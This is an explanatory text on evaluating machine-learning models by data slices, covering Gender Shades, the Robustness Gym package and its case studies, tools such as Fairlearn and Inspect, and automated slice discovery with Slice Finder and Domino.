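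Attributes of people require more judgment. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type instead of race, because skin color varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. Three annotators labeled each photograph on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and a dermatologist gave the definitive label. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", so that a label that was off by one type would usually leave a person in the same group. Dialect is harder still because few datasets record it, so the evaluator has to ask the writers or rely on a classifier's prediction.

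In medicine, evaluators usually slice by metadata, since hospitals already record attributes such as the patient's age and the scanner used. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures don't always follow the attributes developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about properties of the image signal that clinical records don't include. An evaluator who sliced only by metadata would have missed the chest drains unless someone had recorded them.

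### Slicing by skill

Language models perform many different tasks, so it is useful to group test questions by the skill they require or the number of steps in their solution. A single score on a benchmark (a standard test set) can combine results on simple recall with results on long chains of reasoning.

*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compares language models that accept images with experienced intensive-care doctors at reading chest X-rays of patients with a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein. It reports balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases) separately for each task and for good and poor images.

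| Balanced accuracy | Doctors, good images | Doctors, poor images | Models, good images | Models, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter access | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.538 | 0.519 |
| Position of the catheter's tip | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Signs of pneumothorax | 0.773 | 0.986 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The models did little or no better on any task than a program that gives the same answer for every X-ray, which would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Because they had almost no ability to lose, the tiny differences between their scores on good and poor images are not evidence that they were robust to image quality. This could be missed without the doctors' scores. The doctors' score of 0.986 on pneumothorax in poor images should also be read with caution, because few of those images had positive findings.

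### Errors in labels from a language model

Evaluators can also have a language model label each example, for instance by whether a review is sarcastic or how many steps a problem takes. This is much faster than human labeling and works for attributes that no simple rule can capture. But the model's mistakes change which examples are in the slice, and they do the most damage when the attribute is rare.

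Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 reviews are sarcastic and that the model under test gets 60% of these right, compared with 92% of the rest. A language model labels the reviews. It recognizes 90% of the sarcastic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which sounds respectable. The slice then contains 36 sarcastic reviews and 98 that aren't sarcastic. If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes of the model under test, accuracy on this slice will be about

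$$\frac{36 \times 0.60 + 98 \times 0.92}{134} \approx 0.83 .$$

Accuracy now appears to be 83% instead of 60%, which makes a serious weakness look mild. The same error rates would distort accuracy much less on the negation slice, which has 400 reviews. Model A's accuracy there would appear to be about 79% instead of 75%.

The labeler's mistakes may also be related to the model's, especially if the two are similar. Both may read the sarcastic "great, another broken kettle" as praise. The labeler then leaves out of the slice the reviews that the model gets wrong, so the score is again too high. Having people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged reviews would reveal either problem, though the unflagged sample must be large if the attribute is rare.

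### Combinations of attributes

Some failures become clear only when the evaluator combines attributes, as with Microsoft's program in *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru chose parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin types. In April and May 2017 they tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were as follows.

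| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people and 4.7% on lighter-skinned people. The whole difference came from women, as the error rates on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men were almost identical. Someone who looked only at skin type could easily make the mistake of concluding that the program worked less well for darker-skinned people in general.

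The African photographs tended to have lower resolution and vary more in pose than the European ones, which might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were more uniform. Error rates on darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the three programs made errors on lighter-skinned women from South Africa, but the sample included only about 27 of them.

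Even a combination of attributes may not identify the cause of a performance gap. Buolamwini and Gebru note that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the programs' training data. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, shows why it helps to record several attributes. Architectural distortion, a visible disturbance in the structure of the breast tissue, made the model more likely to miss an abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with misses.

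Combining attributes quickly leaves few reviews in each combination. Five yes/no attributes produce $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so the 2,000 reviews would average about 62 per combination. Ten attributes produce 1,024 combinations, averaging about two reviews each. If slices can ignore some attributes, so that "long reviews with negation" counts as a slice whatever the topic, each attribute has three settings (yes, no or either). Five attributes then give $3^5 = 243$ possible slices, including the whole test set.

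Slice sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose each of the five attributes applies independently to 20% of reviews. About 655 reviews would then have none of the attributes, and fewer than one would be expected to have all five. Any given pair would still occur together in about 80 reviews. Because scores on very small slices have wide margins of error, it makes sense to test each attribute alone, then pairs, and larger combinations only where there is a specific reason to expect harm.

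If an important combination is too rare, the evaluator can collect more examples of it. IJB-A contained only about 22 darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a collection with about 270.

### What to test next

Since nobody can test everything at once, Goel and colleagues suggest an order for running tests, while stressing that there is no "silver bullet". They first consider the task. A well-studied task has known weaknesses and often has ready-to-use public test sets, though developers can end up fitting their models to those test sets. A new task may be similar enough to an older one that developers can reuse the older task's tests.

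The right kind of test depends on the evaluator's goal. Subpopulations are suitable for checking whether a model generalizes or whether it treats groups of people differently. Adversarial attacks are a better test for someone worried about spammers evading a filter.

Resources matter too. Testing on subpopulations takes little computing power because it reuses predictions the model has already made, while attacks can take a huge amount. But writing good rules for subpopulations takes time and knowledge of the field. If confidential data are hard to obtain, transformed versions of existing examples can partly substitute for them.

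Earlier results should then guide the next test. Goel and colleagues worked with a Salesforce team that was mainly concerned about bias in a commercial sentiment classifier. They first tested texts containing nine identity-related words and found no drop in performance, so they moved on to topics, where performance on some slices fell by up to 18%. Goel and colleagues also recommend rerunning old tests whenever the model changes, in case it now performs worse on a slice it used to handle well.

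They generally advise starting with coarse slices, such as long and short inputs, and moving on to finer ones that matter for the model's use, such as questions about the Beatles. This saves effort, but evaluators should continue to finer slices even when the coarse scores are good. Pneumothorax was already one of 14 categories, and its AUC of 0.87 would have prompted few people to look for drains. If failure on a fine slice would be dangerous, the evaluator should test that slice from the start, whatever the coarse results.

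## Building and scoring slices with Robustness Gym

Robustness Gym is a free Python package that divides a test set into slices, scores a model on each one and collects the scores in a report. Researchers at Stanford University, Salesforce and the University of North Carolina released it in 2021 and seem to have stopped working on it soon afterwards. Most people who want slice scores today would be better off with another tool, but its design is still worth knowing because writing your own slicing code involves much the same steps.

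### Four kinds of test

In Robustness Gym, a slice is any set of examples used to test some property of a model. It can be part of an existing test set but doesn't have to be. Goel and colleagues distinguish four kinds of slice by where the examples come from.

| Kind | Where the examples come from | Example with film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | A filter applied to existing data | Reviews under 50 words |
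| Transformation | A fixed change to existing data | Reviews with synonyms swapped in |
| Attack | A search for changes that make the model fail | Reviews with "aaaabbbb" added at the end |
| Evaluation set | Another dataset, or newly written examples | Reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

A subpopulation consists of real texts with their original labels, so its score is easy to interpret as a forecast. The score is less useful for finding the cause of errors. For example, reviews with negation may also be longer and angrier than other reviews, and any of these differences could explain a low score.

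A transformation isolates the cause better because the evaluator can compare the model's answers on the same review before and after the change. But the change can make the label wrong. If a program replaces "cheap" with "shoddy" in "a great cheap phone", the review is no longer clearly positive, so a model that changes its answer may be right.

Unlike the other three, an attack depends on the model. The function that builds one takes the model as an input to find which changes cause mistakes. If the company with the customer reviews built an attack against model A and tested both A and B on the resulting texts, A would be at a disadvantage because the search targeted A's weaknesses. A fair comparison needs a separate attack on each model.

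A separate evaluation set can differ from the original data in many ways at once, including topic, style and who labeled it. It is a good test of whether a model performs well on unfamiliar data, but it is hard to tell from a low score what went wrong.

Before 2021 most tools handled only some of these tests. For example, TextAttack generated attacks, while CheckList let users write examples from templates but could not attack a model. Anyone who wanted both had to learn two programs and convert data between them. Robustness Gym let users run TextAttack and the transformation library nlpaug with the same commands as its own filters. Goel and colleagues admit that their four kinds don't cover every possible test.

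### Storing information before building slices

Many slicing rules need information that the text doesn't directly provide. For example, to collect reviews that mention rare names, a program must first find the names. Robustness Gym therefore builds slices in two steps. A `CachedOperation` calculates something about every example and stores the result with it. A `SliceBuilder` then uses the text and the stored results to assign examples to slices.

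The first step is often the slowest. A language-processing library such as spaCy splits each text into words, works out their grammatical roles and marks the names. If the company runs spaCy once on all 2,000 reviews and saves the output, it can use that output to build separate slices of reviews that mention people, reviews that mention places and reviews without a verb. Users can also write their own operation as a function that takes a batch of examples and returns a list with one result for each.

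Robustness Gym's *Quickstart* gives a good explanation of reusing stored results, but its example contains a mistake. It first measures the length of texts by splitting them into words, then warns that a program should split each text only once. The revised code fetches the stored results but discards them and splits the text again, so it returns the right lengths but saves no time.

Evaluators can also apply several builders in a row. For example, they might select reviews that contain negation and then add typing errors to them, to test whether the two difficulties together hurt performance more than either does alone.

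A `TestBench` holds the finished slices and a version number. For each slice, it records the original dataset and the sequence of builders, so that a colleague can reproduce the slice without the original code. A slice score depends on the slicing rule as well as the model, so if someone extends the negation rule to catch "hardly", model A's accuracy on the slice may change even though A has not. The version number lets readers see that the two scores come from different rules.

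The last step is to produce a report, which Robustness Gym can generate as a PDF or as LaTeX code that researchers can paste into the appendix of a paper. Goel and colleagues wanted a standard format because developers were publishing so few results. In September 2020 they collected the model cards for all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. About 65% of the models had a card, but only 28% had one with any text, and 6% had one with any evaluation results.

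### Two slices in code

The simplest builder looks for particular words. Goel and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to test a model of natural language inference for gender bias. In this task the model decides how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first one, the premise. With one small change of name, the code is:

```python
female = HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])
slices = female(snli, ['hypothesis'])
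```

The first line defines the rule, and the second applies it to the hypotheses in SNLI, a large public dataset for this task. Because the rule is separate from the data, the evaluator can apply it to another dataset or to the premises by changing only the second line.

The two-word list of female pronouns leaves out "hers" and "herself". Reading a few dozen of the selected examples is also useful, because a rule that matches letters instead of whole words would find "her" in "there" and "she" in "shelf". The score on this slice alone can't establish gender bias, since sentences about people of either sex may be harder than sentences about dogs or bicycles. The evaluator also needs a slice with "he", "him" and "his" for comparison.

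For properties that come in degrees, such as length, Robustness Gym has `ScoreSubpopulation`. The user supplies a function that gives each example a number and a list of intervals, and each interval becomes a slice. This is a shortened version of the example in the *Quickstart*:

```python
def word_count(batch, columns):
    return [len(text.split()) for text in batch[columns[0]]]

by_length = ScoreSubpopulation(
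    intervals=[(0, 5), (5, 10)], score_fn=word_count)
dataset, slices, membership = by_length(dataset, ['text'])
```

The last line returns three things. The first is the dataset, in which each example now carries a tag for the slices it belongs to. The second is the list of slices, which are themselves small datasets. The third is the membership matrix, a table with one row for each example and one column for each slice. An entry is 1 if the example is in the slice and 0 if it isn't. The dataset in the *Quickstart* has four sentences, which give this matrix:

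| Sentence | Words | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person is walking | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is running | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is sitting | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a person is walking on a street eating a bagel | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Intervals in the table are assumed to include both endpoints, as similar intervals do in Goel and colleagues' paper. A five-word sentence would then belong to both slices, so the weighted sum of slice accuracies would no longer equal average accuracy. Using slices of 0 to 4 and 5 to 10 words avoids the overlap.

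Intervals can also be percentiles. Goel and colleagues use `('90%', '100%')` to select the tenth of SNLI examples whose two sentences differ most in length, to test whether a model treats similar length as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. A percentile interval gives a slice of predictable size, about 200 of the 2,000 reviews for the top tenth, but its cutoff depends on the dataset. The longest tenth might start at 300 words in this year's reviews and at 150 in next year's, so a rise in the score could just mean that the texts got shorter. Fixed intervals are better for comparisons over time, although their slices may be very small.

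One call can combine fixed length ranges with percentile ranges. An example in the Robustness Gym documentation creates slices for texts of 0 to 4 words, texts of 8 to 12 words and the longest fifth of texts. A six-word text might belong to none of these slices, and a ten-word text could belong to two if most texts are short.

### One set of predictions for every slice

The membership matrix also shows why subpopulations are so cheap to test. Let $M_{ij}$ be the entry for example $i$ and slice $j$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The accuracy on slice $j$ is

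$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i M_{ij}\, c_i}{\sum_i M_{ij}} .$$

For model A and the negation slice, the numerator is 300 and the denominator is 400, which gives 75%. The values $c_i$ don't depend on the slice, so once the company has run A on its 2,000 reviews, it can score A on any number of slices by adding up different subsets of the same ones and zeros.

The other tests all need new predictions. Four transformations of the whole test set would require 8,000. An attack that tried ten replacements for each word of a 50-word review could need 500 predictions for that review, or a million for 2,000 reviews of that length. That many predictions could take a long time if the model is slow, and cost a lot if its owner charges for each query.

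The matrix also shows how much slices overlap. Slices $j$ and $k$ share $\sum_i M_{ij} M_{ik}$ examples. If every row sums to 1, each example is in exactly one slice, so the weighted sum holds.

Users have to write their code to reuse the predictions. One loop in the documentation calls the model again for every slice, so a review in five slices would go through the model five times. The example that Goel and colleagues published with the last version of the package instead runs a sentiment model once on a collection of film-review sentences, stores the predictions next to the sentences, and calculates accuracy from them for the whole collection and for the sentences with negation words.

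### Reading a report

Each row of a Robustness Report covers one slice and gives the model's accuracy and F1 score, the distributions of true and predicted labels, and the number of examples. The table shows six rows from a report by Goel and colleagues on a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, tested on SNLI. The three numbers under "true labels" and "predicted labels" are the percentages of "follows", "neither" and "contradicts", in that order.

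| Slice | Accuracy | F1 | True labels | Predicted labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 90.9% | 90.9 | 34, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 34 | 9,840 |
| Many words in common | 92.7% | 91.9 | 52, 29, 19 | 51, 30, 20 | 1,980 |
| Negation in hypothesis | 90.8% | 86.0 | 22, 17, 61 | 23, 13, 64 | 109 |
| Negation in premise | 79.5% | 79.5 | 31, 38, 31 | 38, 26, 36 | 39 |
| Typing errors | 65.8% | 65.4 | 34, 33, 33 | 24, 33, 44 | 9,140 |
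| Attack (BAE) | 80.3% | 78.4 | 13, 58, 29 | 12, 48, 40 | 2,920 |

The model's accuracy on examples with negation in the hypothesis is 90.8%, almost the same as on the whole test set. That is less impressive on this slice because 61% of the examples are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradicts" would get 61% here and only about 33% on the whole set. The F1 score is almost five points lower than the accuracy, which suggests that the model does worse on the two less common labels. The predictions support this, since the model answered "neither" only about 14 times, while about 19 of the 109 examples have that label.

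Comparing the two distributions shows which answer the model overuses. With typing errors, "contradicts" makes up 44% of the predictions but only 33% of the true labels, and most of the difference comes from predicting "follows" too rarely. This is possibly because a misspelled word no longer matches the same word in the other sentence. Similar distributions don't prove the answers are right, though, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. On the whole test set, the two distributions agree to within a percentage point, although the model gets 9% of the examples wrong.

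The worst subpopulation in the table, negation in the premise, has only 39 examples, so its accuracy of 79.5% is a rough estimate. The model made eight mistakes, and four fewer would have raised that accuracy to almost 90%.

The attack row also needs care because its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other rows. The attack slice contains fewer than a third of the test examples, and 58% of its examples have the label "neither", compared with 33% in the whole set, so it is clearly not a random sample. A reader who saw only the accuracies, 80.3% under attack and 65.8% with typing errors, could easily conclude that typing errors are more dangerous than a deliberate attack on the model's weak points.

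### A three-hour test at Salesforce

Goel and colleagues tried the package on three applications. The systems they tested are now more than five years old, so the results are mainly useful as examples of what slicing can find.

The first was the Salesforce sentiment classifier whose performance did not suffer on identity words but fell by up to 18% on some topics. During a three-hour video call, a member of the team that built it provided test data and a way to get predictions, and a Robustness Gym researcher ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor. They scored 172 subpopulations and found that performance dropped on 12. It also dropped 6% on texts with simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and 5% on a public sentiment dataset.

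The session shows how little time and computing power it takes to test subpopulations, since running 172 attacks on a laptop in an afternoon would have been hard. It also revealed weaknesses the team had not been looking for. The team had previously tested mostly on its own private data.

The study is weak evidence that the tool is easy to use. The participant rated Robustness Gym five out of five for ease of use without having operated it, and worked for the same company as several of the authors. The participant also rated attacks five out of five for usefulness, although the account of the session doesn't include any attacks. Goel and colleagues call the drops on the 12 weak slices significant but don't mention a statistical test, and among 172 slices a few will usually look bad by chance.

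They also couldn't check whether the findings led to a better model, because they had no access to the system for training. They could only recommend adding altered examples to the training data.

### Linking names to Wikipedia entries

The second application was entity linking, in which a program finds the names in a text and matches each to the right Wikipedia entry. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" should lead to the car company and the second to the city in Nebraska. Goel and colleagues compared services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three academic systems, Bootleg, REL and WAT. They also tested a crude program called Pop that always chooses the most popular entry with a matching name.

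One test used 100,000 names from Wikipedia, grouped into slices by how often the entity appears there, from very often to hardly at all, and by the clues in the sentence. For example, one slice contained names whose correct entry was not the most popular candidate, even though the most popular was at least five times as popular as the next. Pop always picks the most popular candidate, so it fails on every example in this slice. A system that also does badly on it is probably relying on popularity instead of the clues in the sentence.

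Every system did much better on common entities than on rare ones. Bootleg found the largest share of correct links overall, 12 percentage points more than Microsoft, which led the other two commercial services by over 16. But Google beat Microsoft by more than 11 points on the most popular entities. An overall average would have hidden Google's lead there, and a company that only needed to recognize celebrities might reasonably have chosen Google.

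The other test used AIDA, a standard dataset for the task. Pop beat the best of the three commercial services by 1.7 points, and its mistakes followed a similar pattern to theirs, with low scores on American football, basketball and ice hockey. Goel and colleagues conclude that the commercial services were mostly returning the popular answer. That inference is fair, but similar scores on the same slices could also mean that those slices are hard for all systems, and every system did do worse on American football.

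Capitalization made a large difference for two of the services. Google's F1 score was 54.1% on sentences in which all the names were capitalized and 38.2% on sentences in which none were. Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. The paper first describes Google and Amazon as the sensitive services, but then gives these figures for Google and Microsoft and lists Amazon among the stable systems, so the first "Amazon" is probably a slip. The two sets of sentences may also differ in other ways, so a better test would have been a transformation that put the names in the same sentences into lower case.

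Two other details affect the ranking. Amazon's service marks names but doesn't link them, so Goel and colleagues added a simple text-matching rule, and Amazon's scores partly measure that rule. The slices for the Wikipedia test came from the paper that introduced Bootleg, the winning system, and Christopher Ré is an author of both papers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of slices may partly explain why Bootleg looked so consistent across them. Researchers tend to define slices around the problems they have been working on, so their own system is likely to do well on them. Slices from someone with no stake in the outcome would have been more convincing, though the ones used aren't invalid for that reason. Bootleg also came first on AIDA.

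### Seven summarizers with the same weak spots

In the third application, Goel and colleagues examined seven systems that summarize news articles. Some copy or trim sentences from the article, and others write new ones. The simplest, Lead-3, returns the article's first three sentences. The researchers scored the systems with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

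They built the slices by comparing each article with its reference summary. If $A$ is the article and $S$ the reference, then

$$\text{abstractiveness}(A,S) = 1 - \text{the share of } S\text{'s words that also appear in } A .$$

The same formula works for short sequences of words instead of single words. Distillation reverses the comparison and measures how much of the article is missing from the reference.

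They computed three more properties by matching each sentence of the reference summary to the most similar sentence of the article. The average position of the matches measures how far into the article the important material lies, and the variance measures how widely it is spread. If a three-sentence summary matches sentences 1, 2 and 9, the average position is 4 and the variance is $(9 + 4 + 25)/3$, or about 12.7. A summary that matches sentences 3, 4 and 5 has the same average but a variance of only about 0.7. The third property is whether the summary presents its material in the same order as the article.

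All seven systems did worst when the reference summary left out much of the article, and all struggled when it used many words that weren't in the article. The systems that copied sentences scored at least nine points lower when the important material came late in the article than when it came early. Pegasus, which writes its own sentences, scored 5.9 points lower.

The summarization systems had surprisingly similar weaknesses. On the most abstractive examples, T5 and Lead-3 both scored nine points below their own averages, even though T5 is a large language model that can generate any text and Lead-3 only copies an article's first three sentences.

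Part of this similarity arises because the slices and the scores both depend on word overlap with the reference summary. If 30% of the words in a reference summary don't appear in the article, a program that only copies from the article can match at most 70% of the summary's words. Its highest possible score therefore falls as abstractiveness rises, however well it chooses its sentences. A program that writes freely can exceed that limit only if it picks the same new words as the reference, because ROUGE-1 gives no credit for a good paraphrase. Goel and colleagues suspect that the metric misses real differences between the systems. Human judges might have found that T5 handled the abstractive examples better than Lead-3.

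Another limitation of these slices is that abstractiveness is a property of the reference summary. A newspaper that uses the system on a new article has no reference summary, so it can't tell whether the article belongs to a slice on which the system is weak. Slices by article length or number of names, which Goel and colleagues also used, don't have this problem.

### The package today

Safety CLI's *Robustnessgym* page lists 0.1.3, released on 30 September 2021, as the last version of the package. A 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / robustness-gym / robustness-gym issue stats* shows no new problem reports or proposed changes in the preceding year. Of the 71 changes ever proposed, 67 came from the project's own collaborators, so there were never many outside contributors who could take over the project. The front page of the documentation still describes the package as "under active development".

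The documentation also doesn't match the last version. The documented code stores data in a `Dataset` and slices in a `TestBench`, and a builder returns the dataset, the slices and the membership matrix. The example for version 0.1.3 uses a `DataPanel` and a `DevBench` instead, and its builders return only the slices and the matrix. Code copied from the documentation will probably cause errors in the installed version. The package is a poor choice for a new project, but it may still be useful for reproducing older results or borrowing slicing rules.

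### Other ways to score slices

For subpopulations alone, two lines of ordinary data-analysis code are often enough. With the reviews in a table that has columns for the label, the prediction and the presence of negation, pandas, the standard Python library for tables, needs only this:

```python
reviews['correct'] = reviews['label'] == reviews['prediction']
reviews.groupby('negation')['correct'].agg(['mean', 'count'])
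```

Model A scores 0.95 on the 1,600 reviews without negation and 0.75 on the 400 with it. The output should include the counts for the same reason that a Robustness Report has a size column. This approach works with any model and needs no specialized package, but the evaluator has to record the slicing rules, which a `TestBench` would do automatically.

Fairlearn, a Python library for assessing fairness, has a `MetricFrame` class that takes the true labels, the predictions and one or more columns that define groups, and calculates any number of metrics for each group. It can also resample the data to show how much a score might vary by chance. An example in the Fairlearn documentation also calculates the lowest and highest group scores, their difference and their ratio. When the metric is accuracy, the lowest score is the worst-group accuracy. The groups don't have to be groups of people,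 so a column can record negation instead of sex.

If the evaluator supplies two columns, `MetricFrame` scores every combination of their values. An example in Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* divides 18 cases into six combinations of two to six cases each, and precision ranges from 0 to 1. These extremes mean very little with so few cases. The example includes the count among its metrics, so the reader can see how small each group is.

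For large language models, slicing is usually easier within the program that runs the tests. *Inspect*, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, includes over 200 ready-made evaluations. Its *Scoring Metrics* page explains how the `grouped()` function calculates a metric separately for each value of a property stored with the questions, such as subject or difficulty. Every question must have a value for that property.

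The function also returns an overall figure, which can be an average over individual examples or over groups. The choice can change which model looks better. A leads B by 91% to 90.6% over individual reviews, but B leads by 88.5% to 85% if the two groups count equally. Anyone who publishes the overall figure should therefore state which average it is.

With NVIDIA's language-model evaluator, the user instead writes a scoring function that returns named results for each answer, such as "correct" and "correct_history", and the program averages the results under each name separately. Slices can easily overlap because one answer can have several named results. For example, the answer to a history question with negation could count toward both "correct_history" and "correct_negation".

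Commercial software has similar functions. MATLAB, a program for technical computing, added one in its first release of 2026. According to MathWorks' *sliceMetrics* page, the function works with regression models and with classifiers that choose between two labels. Some of its metrics compare a slice with all the data outside it instead of with the average. Snorkel AI's *Using data slices* describes a platform where data scientists can track a model's scores across slices and use the same slices to select training data. People can also correct an example's slice membership by hand, which is useful for properties such as sarcasm, where an automatic rule will often be wrong.

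For a test set like the company's 2,000 reviews, the group-by code or `MetricFrame` is probably the best choice. `grouped()` is better for a team that already runs its tests in Inspect. Teams that also want transformations or attacks can create the altered texts with a separate library, save them as another dataset with a column for the type of change, and score them with the same code.

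## Searching for failing subpopulations that nobody named

A slicing tool can only score the slices someone has defined. Nobody had defined a slice for pneumothorax without a chest drain, so the network's weakness there went unnoticed until a radiologist read through its mistakes. Slice discovery automates this search with a program that looks for groups of examples on which a model errs unusually often.

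Chung, Kraska and colleagues point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) that the people who build a model may not know the field well enough to predict where it will fail, and that there are too many possible slices to check by hand. A program can check many more, but the slice with the highest error rate may contain only a single misclassified review, so a useful search has to consider a slice's size as well as how badly the model does on it.

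### Combining recorded attributes

Slice Finder, the program that Chung and colleagues built, searches data with recorded attributes. A slice is a set of conditions, such as "country is Germany and education is a bachelor's degree". The program compares the model's average loss on the slice $S$ with its average loss on all the other data, $S'$, and calculates the effect size

$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}} ,$$

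where $\mu$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss between examples. The effect size expresses the gap in units of the usual spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula, so a tiny slice can easily have a large effect size. Slice Finder therefore also applies Welch's t-test, which does depend on the numbers of examples $|S|$ and $|S'|$:

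$$t = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}} .$$

A high $t$ means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of slices to find. The search then goes as follows:

1. Score every slice that has a single condition.
2. Report those that pass both tests, starting with the largest.
3. Add one more condition to each slice that failed a test, and score the results in the same way.

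The program never adds conditions to a slice it has already reported, because the narrower slice would be smaller and harder to interpret.

Suppose the company with the customer reviews records whether each one contains negation, whether it is long and whether it is about a kitchen product. It wants to find two slices on which model A does badly, with an effect size of at least 0.4.

| Slice | Reviews | Errors | Error rate | Error rate elsewhere | Effect size | $t$ |
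|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 400 | 100 | 25% | 5% | 0.58 | 9.0 |
| Long | 500 | 60 | 12% | 8% | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen | 400 | 52 | 13% | 8% | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| Long and kitchen | 100 | 30 | 30% | 7.9% | 0.59 | 4.8 |

Slice Finder reports negation immediately. The gaps for long reviews and kitchen reviews are probably real but too small to report. Three yes/no attributes make 12 possible pairs of conditions, and the program skips the four that include negation. Among the other eight, it finds long kitchen reviews, a slice that neither attribute alone would have revealed. With only 10 of these reviews and three errors, the effect size would still have been 0.55, but $t$ would have been about 1.5, so the slice would have failed the second test.

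Because Slice Finder skips those four pairs, it would miss the problem if A did far worse on long reviews with negation than on short ones. To find it, the company would have to run the search again on the negation slice alone.

SliceLine, a later program by Sagadeeva and Boehm, avoids this problem. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains that SliceLine also goes from single attributes to combinations, but ranks slices by one score that reflects both size and error. A simpler score of this type is the number of errors beyond what the average error rate would produce. Model A's average error rate is 9%, so we would expect 36 errors on the negation slice and 9 on the long kitchen reviews. It actually makes 100 errors on negation, which is 64 extra, and 30 on long kitchen reviews, which is 21 extra. Negation ranks much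 higher by this score, although the two effect sizes are almost equal. Chung and colleagues decided against a weighted sum of size and loss because users would find it hard to choose the weights.

SliceLine drops a slice only if every narrower slice inside it would fail the same requirement. For example, if the minimum size is 150 reviews, the search can drop the 100 long kitchen reviews without checking long kitchen reviews with negation, since adding a condition can't make a slice bigger. *AutoSlicer* (2022) skips any combination that lies inside a slice that is too small or one it has already reported.

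Chung and colleagues tried Slice Finder on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first slice it reported was people who live with their spouse, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. The fifth was the 67 people with a capital gain of exactly $4,386. Its effect size is larger, at 0.94, but it is hard to see how anyone could act on it. On credit card data with anonymized attributes, the program returned slices such as "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00", which are easy to write in code but mean almost nothing to a reader.

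They also tested whether the program could find failures they had planted by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. It did better than a decision tree, which divides the data into separate pieces and so can't report overlapping slices. Both did much better than clustering similar examples.

This kind of search can't find failures tied to an attribute that nobody recorded. A newer approach for images and text, which *FailureAtlas* (2025) calls "tag-then-slice", has people or a language model tag each example and then searches the tags. Tagging greatly extends the list of attributes, but the search is still limited to what the tagger noticed.

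### Grouping similar examples

The alternative is to group examples that a neural network represents similarly, then describe each group in words. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) does this in three steps.

The search starts by turning each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network produces so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs, the network is CLIP, which embeds images and texts in the same space, so the embedding of a photograph of a snowy street lies close to that of the words "snowy street".

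The second step fits a mixture model, which treats every example as a member of one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical location in the space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program chooses the groups that maximize

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma} ,$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$-th group and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the embedding, label and prediction for example $i$. If $\gamma$ is 0, this is ordinary clustering by content. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples having the same kind of error, such as photographs without a bird in which the model saw one.

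In the last step, Domino finds a description for each group. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. If that class is dogs, this removes what all pictures of dogs have in common and leaves what is special about the pictures in the group. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best fits the remainder.

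Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak slice. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created each weak slice by making one type of example rare, by adding a spurious correlation or by corrupting some labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

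Domino, the best method available, missed nearly two thirds of failures that the researchers knew were there. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools can create a "false sense of security". On photographs with spurious correlations, simply sorting examples by their true and predicted labels worked better than Domino's mixture model. A model that relies on a correlation probably makes most of its mistakes where the correlation doesn't hold, so those mistakes already form the failing group. Sorting the errors this way takes a few minutes and is worth doing before trying anything more elaborate.

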